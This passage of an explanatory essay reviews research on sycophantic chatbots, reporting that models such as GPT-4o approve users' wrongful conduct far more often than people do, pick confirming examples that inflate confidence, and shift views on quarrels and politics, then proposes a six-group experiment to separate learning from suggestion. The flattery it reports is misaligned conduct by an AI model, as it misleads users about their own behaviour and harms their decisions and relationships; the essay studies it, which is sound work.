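Cheng and colleagues collected 11,587 questions and statements about people's behaviour and gave them to 11 models. Four were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-4o, and seven were freely downloadable ones from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. Another AI classified the replies as approving or disapproving of what the user had done or planned to do.

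| What the models responded to | Approval by people | Average approval by the models |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 general requests for advice | 39% | about 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as faking a signature | | 47% |

For the first row, the paper reports that the models approved "48% more" than people. This seems to be in percentage points, which gives the 87%. The headline figure, that AI approves 49% more often than humans, is probably in percentage points too, because it matches the average of 48, 51 and 47.

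The percentages cover only replies that clearly took a side. A typical model did so for only about 885 of the 3,027 general requests. The human rate in the second row is 0% because the researchers picked only posts whose author the community had condemned, so any approval from a model would exceed it.

The Decoder describes one of the Reddit cases, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was wrong. The most popular answer explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

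A chatbot that approves often can still give informative verdicts, as long as it approves of good behaviour more often than bad. Suppose it approves of 95% of the people the community would clear (a made-up figure) and 51% of those the community would condemn. Its approval multiplies by only about 1.9 the odds that the community would clear someone, but its disapproval divides those odds by about 10. The man therefore has good reason to listen if such a chatbot tells him he should have gone to the dinner.

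However, Reddit may be an unfair comparison. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) argue in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* that its users are expected to be argumentative. They instead recruited ordinary people to advise others on a charity donation and gave ChatGPT-5.5 similar instructions. By Cheng and colleagues' criteria, 87% of the AI advisers approved of what the person was doing, compared with 47% of the human advisers. So the difference doesn't depend on Reddit and hasn't disappeared with newer models.

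### What a verdict does to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to compare the effects of approval and disapproval. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from Reddit in which the community had blamed the author but GPT-4o had not. They were randomly assigned to read either a reply that approved of their behaviour or one that agreed with the community. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an approving or a disapproving chatbot. In all three experiments, participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising.

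| Experiment | Feeling "in the right", approval compared with disapproval | Willingness to make amends, approval compared with disapproval |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the imagined conflict. Of those who read the disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read the approving one. The effects on ratings were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people knew much more about their own quarrels than the chatbot did and had already formed an opinion.

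These effects are much clearer than those of the random statements about values in the kidney studies. The replies contained a verdict on the behaviour that people were about to rate, along with reasons. In the imagined conflicts, people read one of two opposite verdicts on the same behaviour, chosen at random, and moved towards the one they read. That looks like suggestion, although some may have found the reasons convincing. People do seem to pay attention to reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants adopted an AI's moral advice less often when the AI justified it badly.

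None of the three experiments asked people to judge a new conflict afterwards. So they show how a verdict affects someone's view of the conflict it concerns, but not whether that person would judge the next one differently. In the experiment with real conflicts, nobody independently assessed who had been at fault, so some of the people who became more sure of themselves may have been right.

It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from approval. The experiments had no neutral chatbot and no group that went without a chatbot, so the disapproving replies may have caused much of the difference by making people doubt themselves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot. In an additional study with 1,099 people, those who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person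 in a conflict no more than those who had talked to the neutral one did, and they were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. In a three-week trial by the same researchers, the sycophantic chatbot made people no more certain of their views than the neutral one did.

Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues may have found little difference between their two chatbots because people took replies from both as approval. If so, a chatbot might do harm just by failing to criticise, and measuring that harm would require a comparison group with no chatbot.

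Telling people that an AI had written the reply didn't reduce its effect on their judgements. In the second experiment, the half of participants who believed a human had written it trusted it more and rated it more highly, but it shifted their judgements about as much as it shifted those of participants who believed an AI had written it. A warm, human-like tone made no reliable difference to participants' judgements. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may partly explain their effect.

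### Why people's ratings are a poor guide

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated replies from the AI that approved of them 9% to 15% higher in quality than disapproving replies. They also trusted that AI more and were more willing to use it again, and many described it as "objective" or "fair". A company that relied on such ratings to improve its chatbot would tend to make it more flattering.

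Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 people to try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose one to continue with. Nearly 55% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it had understood them best or was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice. People can evidently prefer a chatbot that approves of them without thinking it gives the best advice.

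In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, participants found a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when the researchers made it more flattering than usual. The usual level of flattery may already be about as much as most people like.

### Confidence that grows without discovery

Without an answer key, researchers often have to rely on how confident people feel. Batista and Griffiths show why confidence can be misleading. Their 2, 4, 6 task has a right answer ("three even numbers"), so they could compare people's confidence with their success in finding it.

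Participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. They did this three times, and GPT-5.1 supplied the second and third sequences. The researchers varied its instructions:

| How the chatbot chose sequences | People who found the rule | Change in confidence between first and third guess |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
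| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without a right answer to check, researchers would have seen only the last column. The ordinary chatbot would have seemed helpful and the random numbers harmful, even though five times as many people found the rule with the random numbers as with the chatbot. Losing confidence made sense for people whose first guess was too narrow.

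The ordinary chatbot probably raised confidence because it chose examples that fit each guess, and people mistook them for independent evidence. A man could make the same mistake if he tells a chatbot that his friend is too demanding and gets back a list of things demanding friends do.

One possible reason random numbers worked better than deliberate contradiction is that a contradiction such as 2, 8, 14 rules out "going up by two" but still fits "even numbers in increasing order", while random sequences could rule out both. The confidence figures are a little uncertain, because 16% of the people who saw random numbers never gave a final rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. People are also much less attached to a guess about numbers than to their view of a friend.

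Something similar seems to happen with political opinions, which matter more to people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues with more than 3,000 Americans. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot about issues such as gun control became more extreme and certain in their views, while those who talked to a disagreeable one became less so. Participants considered the sycophantic chatbot unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased.

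The third experiment separated the effects of validation and one-sided facts. The facts accounted for most of the change in opinions, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits Batista and Griffiths' argument that the choice of evidence causes the harm. But the chatbots had instructions to agree or disagree, and *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* notes that ordinary models had no effect on people's attitudes in these experiments.

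### A flattering chatbot that moderated people's choices

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* provides the best evidence against a simple explanation based on flattery. Its 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to give a stranger or invest in shares. They first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to talk to an ordinary chatbot, talk to a more flattering one, or decide without a chatbot.

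The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. Yet people who talked to it ended up less extreme. The average gap between those who had leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than without the chatbot, a reduction of about a fifth. Of 249 researchers surveyed for the paper, 82% had expected the gap to grow.

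Flattery changed which arguments the chatbot raised but had no reliable effect on the gap. The more flattering chatbot was 59 points more likely to raise an argument that supported the person's leaning. The paper's explanation is that even a flattering chatbot mentions some opposing arguments, which people are most likely to have overlooked. About 38% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments went against the person's leaning.

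This result may not contradict Cheng and colleagues, because the two papers made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, while *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* compared a mildly flattering chatbot with no chatbot. The decisions also differed. Few people's self-respect depends on how they divide a savings budget, but a verdict on a quarrel reflects on a person's character.

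Moving towards the middle isn't always an improvement either. If the people who leaned towards giving a lot were right, a conversation that made them give less made their decision worse. People made slightly smaller errors on the tasks with right answers, but that doesn't show that their moral decisions improved.

### Spending, well-being and donations

A chatbot could change how people spend their money without teaching them much. For example, someone might save more after talking to it about their budget but understand no better how much they need to save. That would be closer to suggestion than to learning. People can still benefit from good advice they don't understand, but it is less likely to help them make a new decision on their own.

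Researchers need a standard to judge whether such changes are improvements. *AI Financial Advice* uses life-cycle theory, which describes how people should save and invest over a lifetime. The researchers asked a representative sample to write questions about spending and investing, gave these to GPT-5.2 and simulated the results of following its advice. The advice would have brought people's behaviour closer to the theory, with larger savings buffers, wider use of diversified share funds and fewer shares as they got older. This is reassuring if the theory suits the person, but scoring people's choices against it has the same weakness as scoring kidney choices against national policy.

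Researchers can also ask people how they feel later. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, that recruited 2,302 people in the UK. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies.

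Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, whose conversations had been about other topics. The 16-point difference is therefore more informative than the 75.6%, though it also relies on self-reports. Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had acted on the advice.

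Their well-being did not improve more than the control group's. Discussing a problem temporarily lowered well-being, but there was no lasting difference. People whose chatbot had access to personal details followed its advice slightly more often than people whose chatbot did not (77.7% against 73.6%), and they reported higher well-being.

The trial shows that many people will act on a chatbot's advice even when there is no sign that doing so makes them happier. The lack of a lasting benefit doesn't show that the advice was bad, because one conversation is unlikely to have a large effect on someone's life and many other things affect well-being over three weeks. Everyone also talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show how people would have felt without one.

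People can also admire an AI's advice without acting on it. Maier and colleagues entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Those with an adviser first stated a provisional amount so that the adviser could respond to it.

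| Adviser | Average donation |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 |
| Another person | £28.30 |
| None | £30.40 |

Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by more than 0.9 standard deviations on each measure, but the donations did not differ reliably. The AI wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers, but when they suggested an amount, the average suggestion was almost the same, at £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for the humans.

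The result doesn't rule out an effect, since the paper's figures imply that donations with the AI could plausibly have been anywhere from about £10 lower, a third of the average donation, to £1 higher than without an adviser. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that an AI people prefer has influenced them. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the AI that changed their minds about a quarrel, but Maier and colleagues' participants preferred an AI that apparently changed very little.

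### Telling the story from the other side

Even without an answer key, researchers can detect some errors in a chatbot's verdicts. One test is to describe the same events to the chatbot from each person's point of view. If it tells the man he was right to skip the dinner and tells his friend that skipping it was selfish, at least one of those verdicts is wrong.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports a similar test. The researchers wrote two opening messages for each of the 30 decisions, one for each way a user might lean. The ordinary chatbot was 23 percentage points more likely to raise an argument for an option when the user leaned towards it. The researchers also sent the messages to 54 other models from eight companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot, and their sycophancy showed no clear trend over time.

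*AI Financial Advice* found that GPT-5.2 recommended different shareholdings to men and women. Two thirds of the difference came from men and women writing different questions, and the other third from the gender label.

A chatbot's verdict can change for reasons other than flattery. The friend may mention that the man had already cancelled twice, and a good judge would take that into account. The test is therefore most convincing when both versions contain the same facts and differ only in who is asking. Even then, a stated leaning can be relevant, because someone who leans towards the cheaper coffee has revealed something about their taste.

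A chatbot can also pass the test and still be biased. If it always sided with the person who had been working, it would give the man and his friend the same verdict, and it would have the same bias in the next quarrel.

### Asking again

Researchers can also easily check a chatbot's feedback for noise by asking the same question several times. If the chatbot approves of a choice on Monday and disapproves on Tuesday, with nothing changed, at least one of the answers must be wrong.

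A consistency check can't detect bias, because a chatbot that approves of everything is perfectly consistent. Some inconsistency is also reasonable. When a case is finely balanced, a chatbot that sometimes favors one option and sometimes the other may reflect the difficulty better than one that always gives the same confident answer.

Maier and colleagues also found that ChatGPT-5.5's answers to a direct question were a poor guide to what it told people in conversation. When they asked it directly how to divide the £97, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts, but in conversations with participants it suggested giving less than £37 on average. Testing whether its advice is consistent therefore requires repeating whole conversations, which is difficult because people rarely have the same conversation twice.

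### Asking other judges

A third test is to compare the chatbot's verdict with the verdicts of people who have no stake in the matter. Cheng and colleagues used the Reddit community's verdicts, and they report that their conclusions also held with paid online judges.

How good chatbots' feedback seems depends on who judges it. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked chatbots' advice on well-being above the most popular advice on Reddit, both overall and for effectiveness, so Reddit users' judgements are not obviously the better standard. But the experts were rating advice rather than verdicts on people's choices, so a chatbot could rank highly and still approve of choices too often.

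Human judges can also agree on a wrong verdict. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their human verdicts may reflect the norms of a particular population, and their experiments included only English speakers in the United States. Members of a Reddit community may also agree because they have all read only the poster's side of the story. Researchers who choose posts with a clear consensus leave out the difficult cases in which people most need help.

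### Asking the person later

Finally, researchers can ask people weeks or months later whether they still endorse what they did. This method allows for differences in what people value, which outside judges may overlook. The woman who spent her savings on a trip may be the best judge of whether it was worth the money.

But the chatbot may have influenced how the person judges the choice, as well as the choice itself. Someone who has accepted that they were in the right will probably still think so a month later. Most of Krügel and colleagues' participants believed ChatGPT's advice had not affected their moral judgements, though it had. The Swedish participants who explained political answers they had never given still favoured those answers a week later.

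Making a choice can also keep a person from seeing evidence against it. If the man decides that he owes his friend no apology, he will never see how the friend would have responded to one. If they drift apart, he may conclude that the friendship was never very strong.

The friend's opinion would help because the chatbot hasn't influenced it, but the friend also has a stake in the answer. Researchers could also compare people who received opposite verdicts by chance on similar choices. If both groups later endorsed the verdict they had received, their endorsement would be little evidence of whether the chatbot had been right.

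## A study design that separates learning from suggestion

Giving people opposite verdicts at random is just as useful when a task has an answer key. It is one part of a design that can separate learning from suggestion. Earlier experiments used many of the other parts, but never all together. Glickman and Sharot used accurate and biased algorithms, but the bias in their dots experiment went in only one direction, and they did not retest people without the algorithm. Chan and colleagues pushed people in opposite directions but gave nobody a genuine assessment. Wu and colleagues tested people alone before and after giving them an AI, but the AI was always right.

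### Six groups

Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI's verdicts help people read wrist X-rays. A computer randomly assigns each participant to one of six groups. Everyone labels each X-ray "fracture" or "healthy", and the groups differ only in the message shown after each answer.

| Group | Message after each answer |
|---|---|
| No feedback | "Answer recorded" |
| Accurate | "Right" or "wrong", following the answer key |
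| Random | "Right" or "wrong", in an order recorded from an earlier participant with accurate feedback |
| Biased towards "fracture" | "Right" or "wrong", but treating half of the healthy wrists as fractured |
| Biased towards "healthy" | "Right" or "wrong", but treating half of the fractured wrists as healthy |
| Always approving | "Right" |

The random group should see verdicts replayed from someone else's accurate feedback, a method called a yoked control, so that both groups get about the same mixture of praise and criticism. If a coin decided each verdict, the random group would see "wrong" half the time, while people with accurate feedback who got 70% right would see it only 30% of the time. The random group might then do worse simply because they were discouraged. The recordings should come from a pilot study, because replaying verdicts from the current accurate group would mean testing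 that group first. *Neurofeedback-Linked Suppression of Cortical β Bursts Speeds Up Movement Initiation* points out that a fixed order like this would reveal to the experimenters who was in which group.

The two biased programs each judge 75% of the wrists correctly. People may learn something from the correct verdicts, but they should learn about as much in either group. A reliable difference in criterion between the groups would therefore come from the direction of the programs' errors.

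The accurate group shows only whether people can learn from correct verdicts. To test whether people learn from a particular AI product, researchers could add a seventh group that receives that product's actual feedback.

### Four phases

1. **Baseline.** Participants read 100 X-rays without feedback.
2. **Feedback.** They read 200 more. They answer and rate their confidence before each message appears.
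3. **Unaided test.** They read 100 new X-rays without messages, mixed with 20 from the feedback phase.
4. **Delayed test.** A week later, they read another 100 new X-rays without messages.

Half of the wrists in each phase are fractured. The computer also varies which images each person sees in each phase. Otherwise, people could seem to lose skill only because the later images were harder, as may have happened with Rani and colleagues' news images.

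People answer before they see the AI's verdict on each wrist X-ray, so they cannot copy it. The researchers score the 20 repeated X-rays separately to check whether people remember individual answers. The delayed test matters because a shift in criterion may not last. In Aberg and Herzog's study the shift disappeared overnight, and Yang and colleagues found that judgement recovered once false feedback stopped.

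### What each explanation predicts

Researchers should write down the results they would expect under each explanation before they collect any data. Hohn, Tiemann and colleagues (2025) published four possible patterns of results in advance for their study of brain activity and pain, *Neurofeedback and attention modulate somatosensory alpha oscillations but not pain perception*. The table gives the expected results for the X-rays, as changes between the baseline and the unaided test.

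| Explanation | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Rises most with accurate feedback and somewhat with either bias, but no more with random or approving feedback than with none | Same in both biased groups | Rises where accuracy rises |
| Suggestion | Same in all groups | Moves towards "fracture" with one bias and "healthy" with the other | Rises with constant approval, whatever the accuracy |
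| Practice | Rises equally in all groups | Any change is the same in all groups | Any change is the same in all groups |
| Motivation | Differs between no feedback and random feedback | Same in both biased groups | Depends on how often people see "right" |
| Copying or remembering | No change on new wrists | No change on new wrists, but answers to repeated wrists match the program's verdicts | Returns to baseline without the program |

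Several of these explanations can be true at once, so a real result will probably be a mixture.

A change in criterion within one group is weak evidence of suggestion, because *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning* suggests that a person's leaning towards one answer can shrink as they practise with feedback. Rising confidence is a reason to suspect suggestion only when accuracy doesn't rise too. In *Metacognitive Confidence Increases with, but Does Not Determine, Visual Perceptual Learning*, confidence and sensitivity rose together as people practised, although people got no better at telling which of their own answers were right.

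### An invented result

All the numbers in this table are invented. They show average results in the unaided test, on new wrists only.

| Group | Hits | False alarms | Correct | d′ | c | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at baseline | 70% | 30% | 70% | 1.05 | 0 | 70% |
| No feedback | 72% | 28% | 72% | 1.17 | 0 | 72% |
| Accurate | 82% | 18% | 82% | 1.83 | 0 | 81% |
| Random | 74% | 26% | 74% | 1.29 | 0 | 73% |
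| Biased towards "fracture" | 86% | 34% | 76% | 1.49 | −0.33 | 77% |
| Biased towards "healthy" | 66% | 14% | 76% | 1.49 | 0.33 | 77% |
| Always approving | 72% | 28% | 72% | 1.17 | 0 | 86% |

The accurate group improved by 12 percentage points. People without feedback improved by 2 points, presumably through practice, so a study without comparison groups could overstate the effect of feedback. The random group improved by 4 points, and the extra 2 are the effect of being assessed at all. The accurate group improved by 8 points more than the random group. Both groups saw the same words about equally often, so this difference comes from the information in the verdicts. The accurate group's d′ was also higher, at 1.83 against 1.29, so the information had made people better at telling broken wrists from sound ones.

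To measure suggestion, the researchers compared the two biased groups. Both had the same sensitivity, but one called 60% of the wrists fractured and the other 40%, so the false verdicts had shifted people's criterion in the direction of the program's errors. In this invented study, people both learned from the feedback and were swayed by it. If the accurate group had scored only 74%, like the random group, the researchers would have had evidence of suggestion but not of learning.

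Comparing approval with random feedback shows the effect of flattery, since neither is informative. The group that received approval was 13 points more confident than the random group but slightly less accurate.

Suppose that a week later the accurate group still gets 80% right and the random group gets 74%, while one biased group calls 52% of wrists fractured and the other calls 48%. Then most of what people learned has lasted, and most of the suggestion has faded.

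The researchers have to test the difference between the groups directly, as Ros, Enriquez-Geppert and colleagues insist in *Consensus on the reporting and experimental design of clinical and cognitive-behavioural neurofeedback*. A significant improvement on baseline in the accurate group but not in the random group doesn't show that the groups differ. Gains of 5 and 4 points are nearly the same, yet one could be statistically significant and the other not.

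### How many people the study needs

The number of people depends on how much they differ from one another and on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size, the usual approximation is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (spread ÷ difference)²

The spread is the standard deviation among people in the same group. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

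| Spread between people | Difference to detect | People per group | People in six groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 5 points | 63 | 378 |
| 10 points | 2.5 points | 251 | 1,506 |
| 30 points | 15 points | 63 | 378 |
| 30 points | 5 points | 565 | 3,390 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. With a spread of 30 points and groups of 65, about the size Chan and colleagues used, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more. With the spread of 36 that some of their figures imply, the smallest difference it can reliably detect is about 18 points. If AI assessments really had shifted choices by 11 points, the largest gap Chan and colleagues found, a study with that group size and a spread of 36 would have had only about a 40% chance of detecting it.

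Giving two groups feedback biased in opposite directions makes suggestion easier to detect. If each bias moves people's answers by 2.5 points, the groups end up 5 points apart, so the researchers need 63 people per group rather than the 251 needed to compare one biased group with a neutral one.

The baseline also reduces the number of participants the study needs, because the researchers can adjust for each person's starting skill. If baseline and test scores correlate at 0.7, the adjustment roughly halves that number.

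Dropout and multiple comparisons both raise the number of participants needed. If a fifth of participants don't return for the delayed test, 63 becomes 79. The design also involves at least four comparisons, and four independent tests at the 5% level would have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive. Dividing the 5% among them raises 63 to about 90. The researchers can avoid this second increase by naming one main comparison in advance.

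Ros and colleagues recommend basing a study's size on the smallest difference that would matter in practice, rather than the difference earlier studies found. Journals tend to publish striking results, so published effects are often overestimates, and a study planned around them will be too small.

### What sham feedback revealed about brain training

Researchers have used many of these controls to study neurofeedback, in which people watch a display of their own brain activity and try to change it, often as a medical treatment. A control group can receive sham feedback, such as a recording of someone else's brain activity that they are told is their own.

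*Double-Blind Placebo-Controlled Randomized Clinical Trial of Neurofeedback for Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* (2021) reports a trial in which 142 children received either real or sham feedback. By the end of treatment, parents' and teachers' ratings of inattention had improved by about 1.5 standard deviations in both groups, with a difference of only 0.01 between them. Without the sham group, neurofeedback would have looked very effective. Children who had received real feedback needed less medication at the 13-month follow-up. But *Neurofeedback for Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* (2023) found that this difference was no longer statistically significant after 25 months, and parents' ratings still did not differ reliably between the groups.

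Every group in the trial received training, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from attending the sessions and how much from growing older. The X-ray design therefore needs both a random group and a group without feedback.

Adding a control group that gets no feedback is also not enough. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of neurofeedback training efficacy and neural mechanisms* covers trials in post-traumatic stress disorder, and the three largest effects came from studies whose control groups received no sham training. Those effects could be partly due to people's hopes for the treatment and the attention they received.

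Feedback can also improve people's performance on what it measures without helping them. *Better than sham?* (2017) describes 25 people with insomnia who had 12 sessions of real feedback and 12 of sham. They reported similar improvements with both, but recordings of their sleep showed no improvement. In *Neurofeedback or Neuroplacebo?*, Thibault, Lifshitz and Raz (2017) note that real feedback had helped the patients strengthen the brain signal they were training, but this learning didn't improve their sleep. Someone who gets better at reading practice X-rays might likewise be no better at diagnosing patients.

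Neurofeedback researchers have also trained groups in opposite directions. *Control Freaks* (Sorger, Scharnowski and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that trained one group to produce brain activity associated with liking a face and another to produce activity associated with disliking one. Faces that people had rated as neutral became more attractive to the first group and less attractive to the second. Motivation and faith in the technology can't easily explain these opposite changes, as long as people don't know which change the researchers expect.

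Despite these advantages, good controls are uncommon. *EEG-Based Neurofeedback in Athletes and Non-Athletes* found that 29% of the studies it reviewed gave participants plausible feedback that did not depend on what they did, and another 6% gave feedback unrelated to their bodies' activity.

### Blinding and belief

In the X-ray study, neither the participants nor the staff who deal with them should know which kind of feedback each participant is receiving. This is easier than in neurofeedback, because software can assign the groups and deliver every message. The analyst can work with coded group names until the analysis is finished.

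People without feedback will know that they are getting none, but the researchers can avoid telling them that others are getting it, so that they don't feel disadvantaged.

Random feedback is hard to disguise. Someone who gets accurate feedback rarely sees "wrong" after an answer they were sure of, but someone who gets replayed verdicts sees it as often after those answers as after guesses, and may become frustrated and stop trying. According to Sorger and colleagues, participants in some neurofeedback studies noticed that sham feedback was unrelated to their efforts, and many studies never checked whether participants had noticed. Using X-rays with few obvious fractures would help, because people would seldom be certain that a verdict was false.

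After the delayed test, the researchers should ask participants how accurate they thought the program was, whether they believed its feedback was genuine and how hard they had tried. Asking earlier might make people suspicious. In the neurofeedback trial with children, only about a quarter correctly guessed that they had received the control treatment. If many more people doubt the random feedback than the accurate feedback, some of the gap between those groups may come from lost interest rather than from the information in the feedback. A random-feedback group that scored below the group without feedback would also suggest lost interest.

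The researchers should also check that the replayed verdicts were unrelated to the correct answers. *Activity or connectivity?*, a neurofeedback study of Huntington's disease, did a similar check and found only a very low correlation between the sham signal and participants' own brain activity.

People who did not believe the feedback was genuine should stay in the main analysis. Removing them would leave unusually trusting people in the group given random feedback, while the group given accurate feedback would keep nearly everyone. Chan and colleagues excluded 59 people from their third study because they could not correctly report their assessment or its source. The control group had no assessment to remember, so these exclusions may have made the groups less comparable.

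### Giving people false feedback

Three of the six groups receive some false verdicts by design, and the approving group receives one whenever a member makes a mistake. The harm depends on the task. A medical student who learns to overlook fractures might miss one in a real patient, especially because the researchers can't correct the false verdicts until after the delayed test. Researchers could reduce this risk by recruiting people who don't treat patients, or by inventing a disease, as Vicente and Matute did. For moral choices, invented quarrels are safer than real ones, because a false verdict on a real quarrel might lead someone to lose a friend.

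Participants can agree in advance to some deception. Sorger and colleagues distinguish between telling people beforehand that a study involves deception, without saying what it is, and revealing it only at the end. Advance notice lets people take the deception into account when deciding whether to participate, but it could make them distrust the feedback. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, a general warning about AI errors halved the mistakes people later made alone. If everyone receives the same notice, the groups remain comparable, but all the effects may be smaller than with an AI that people trusted.

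At the end, the researchers should tell people which verdicts were false and show them the correct answers. Telling people may not be enough to undo the effect of false feedback, so those who received it should also get a round of practice with accurate feedback. In Herzog and Fahle's experiment, people's answers recovered faster when true feedback replaced false feedback than when the feedback merely stopped. The practice also gives participants the training that the accurate-feedback group received, much as neurofeedback researchers can offer real treatment to people who had the sham treatment.

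### Adapting the design when there is no answer key

Without an answer key, researchers can't give accurate feedback or calculate d′ and c, so they can't use this design to detect learning. They can still detect suggestion by comparing the effects of two opposite kinds of feedback, which doesn't require knowing which is right.

Participants judge 20 quarrels like the one about the missed birthday dinner. After each, one group reads a verdict that usually favours the person who put work first, and another reads one that usually favours the friend. Other groups read random verdicts, constant approval or nothing. Everyone then judges new quarrels alone, immediately and a week later. If the first group sides with the person who put work first in 60% of the new quarrels and the second group does so in 45%, the direction of the verdicts made a difference of 15 percentage points. Comparing both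 groups with the one that read nothing shows whether verdicts for one side moved people more than verdicts for the other.

The verdicts should come without reasons, so that a shift can't result from one side's better arguments. Two more groups could receive the same verdicts with reasons, to measure how much the reasons add.

Feedback about a person's values can be true or false even when no choice is right or wrong. In the kidney task, researchers could use each participant's baseline choices to calculate how much weight that person gave to life expectancy. Half of the participants would read a true description of their own choices, and half would read a description of someone else's choices, presented as their own. If both descriptions had the same effect, people would be accepting whatever they read about themselves. If true descriptions made people's later choices more consistent, those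 people might have learned something about their own priorities, although consistent choices can still be unfair.

Several questions with nearly undisputed answers, placed in the unaided test, could also show whether feedback had made people worse at easy choices, though not whether it had made them better at hard ones. Chan and colleagues used one such question to catch people who weren't paying attention. Participants chose between two patients without dependents, one of whom would live for one year after a transplant and the other for 20.
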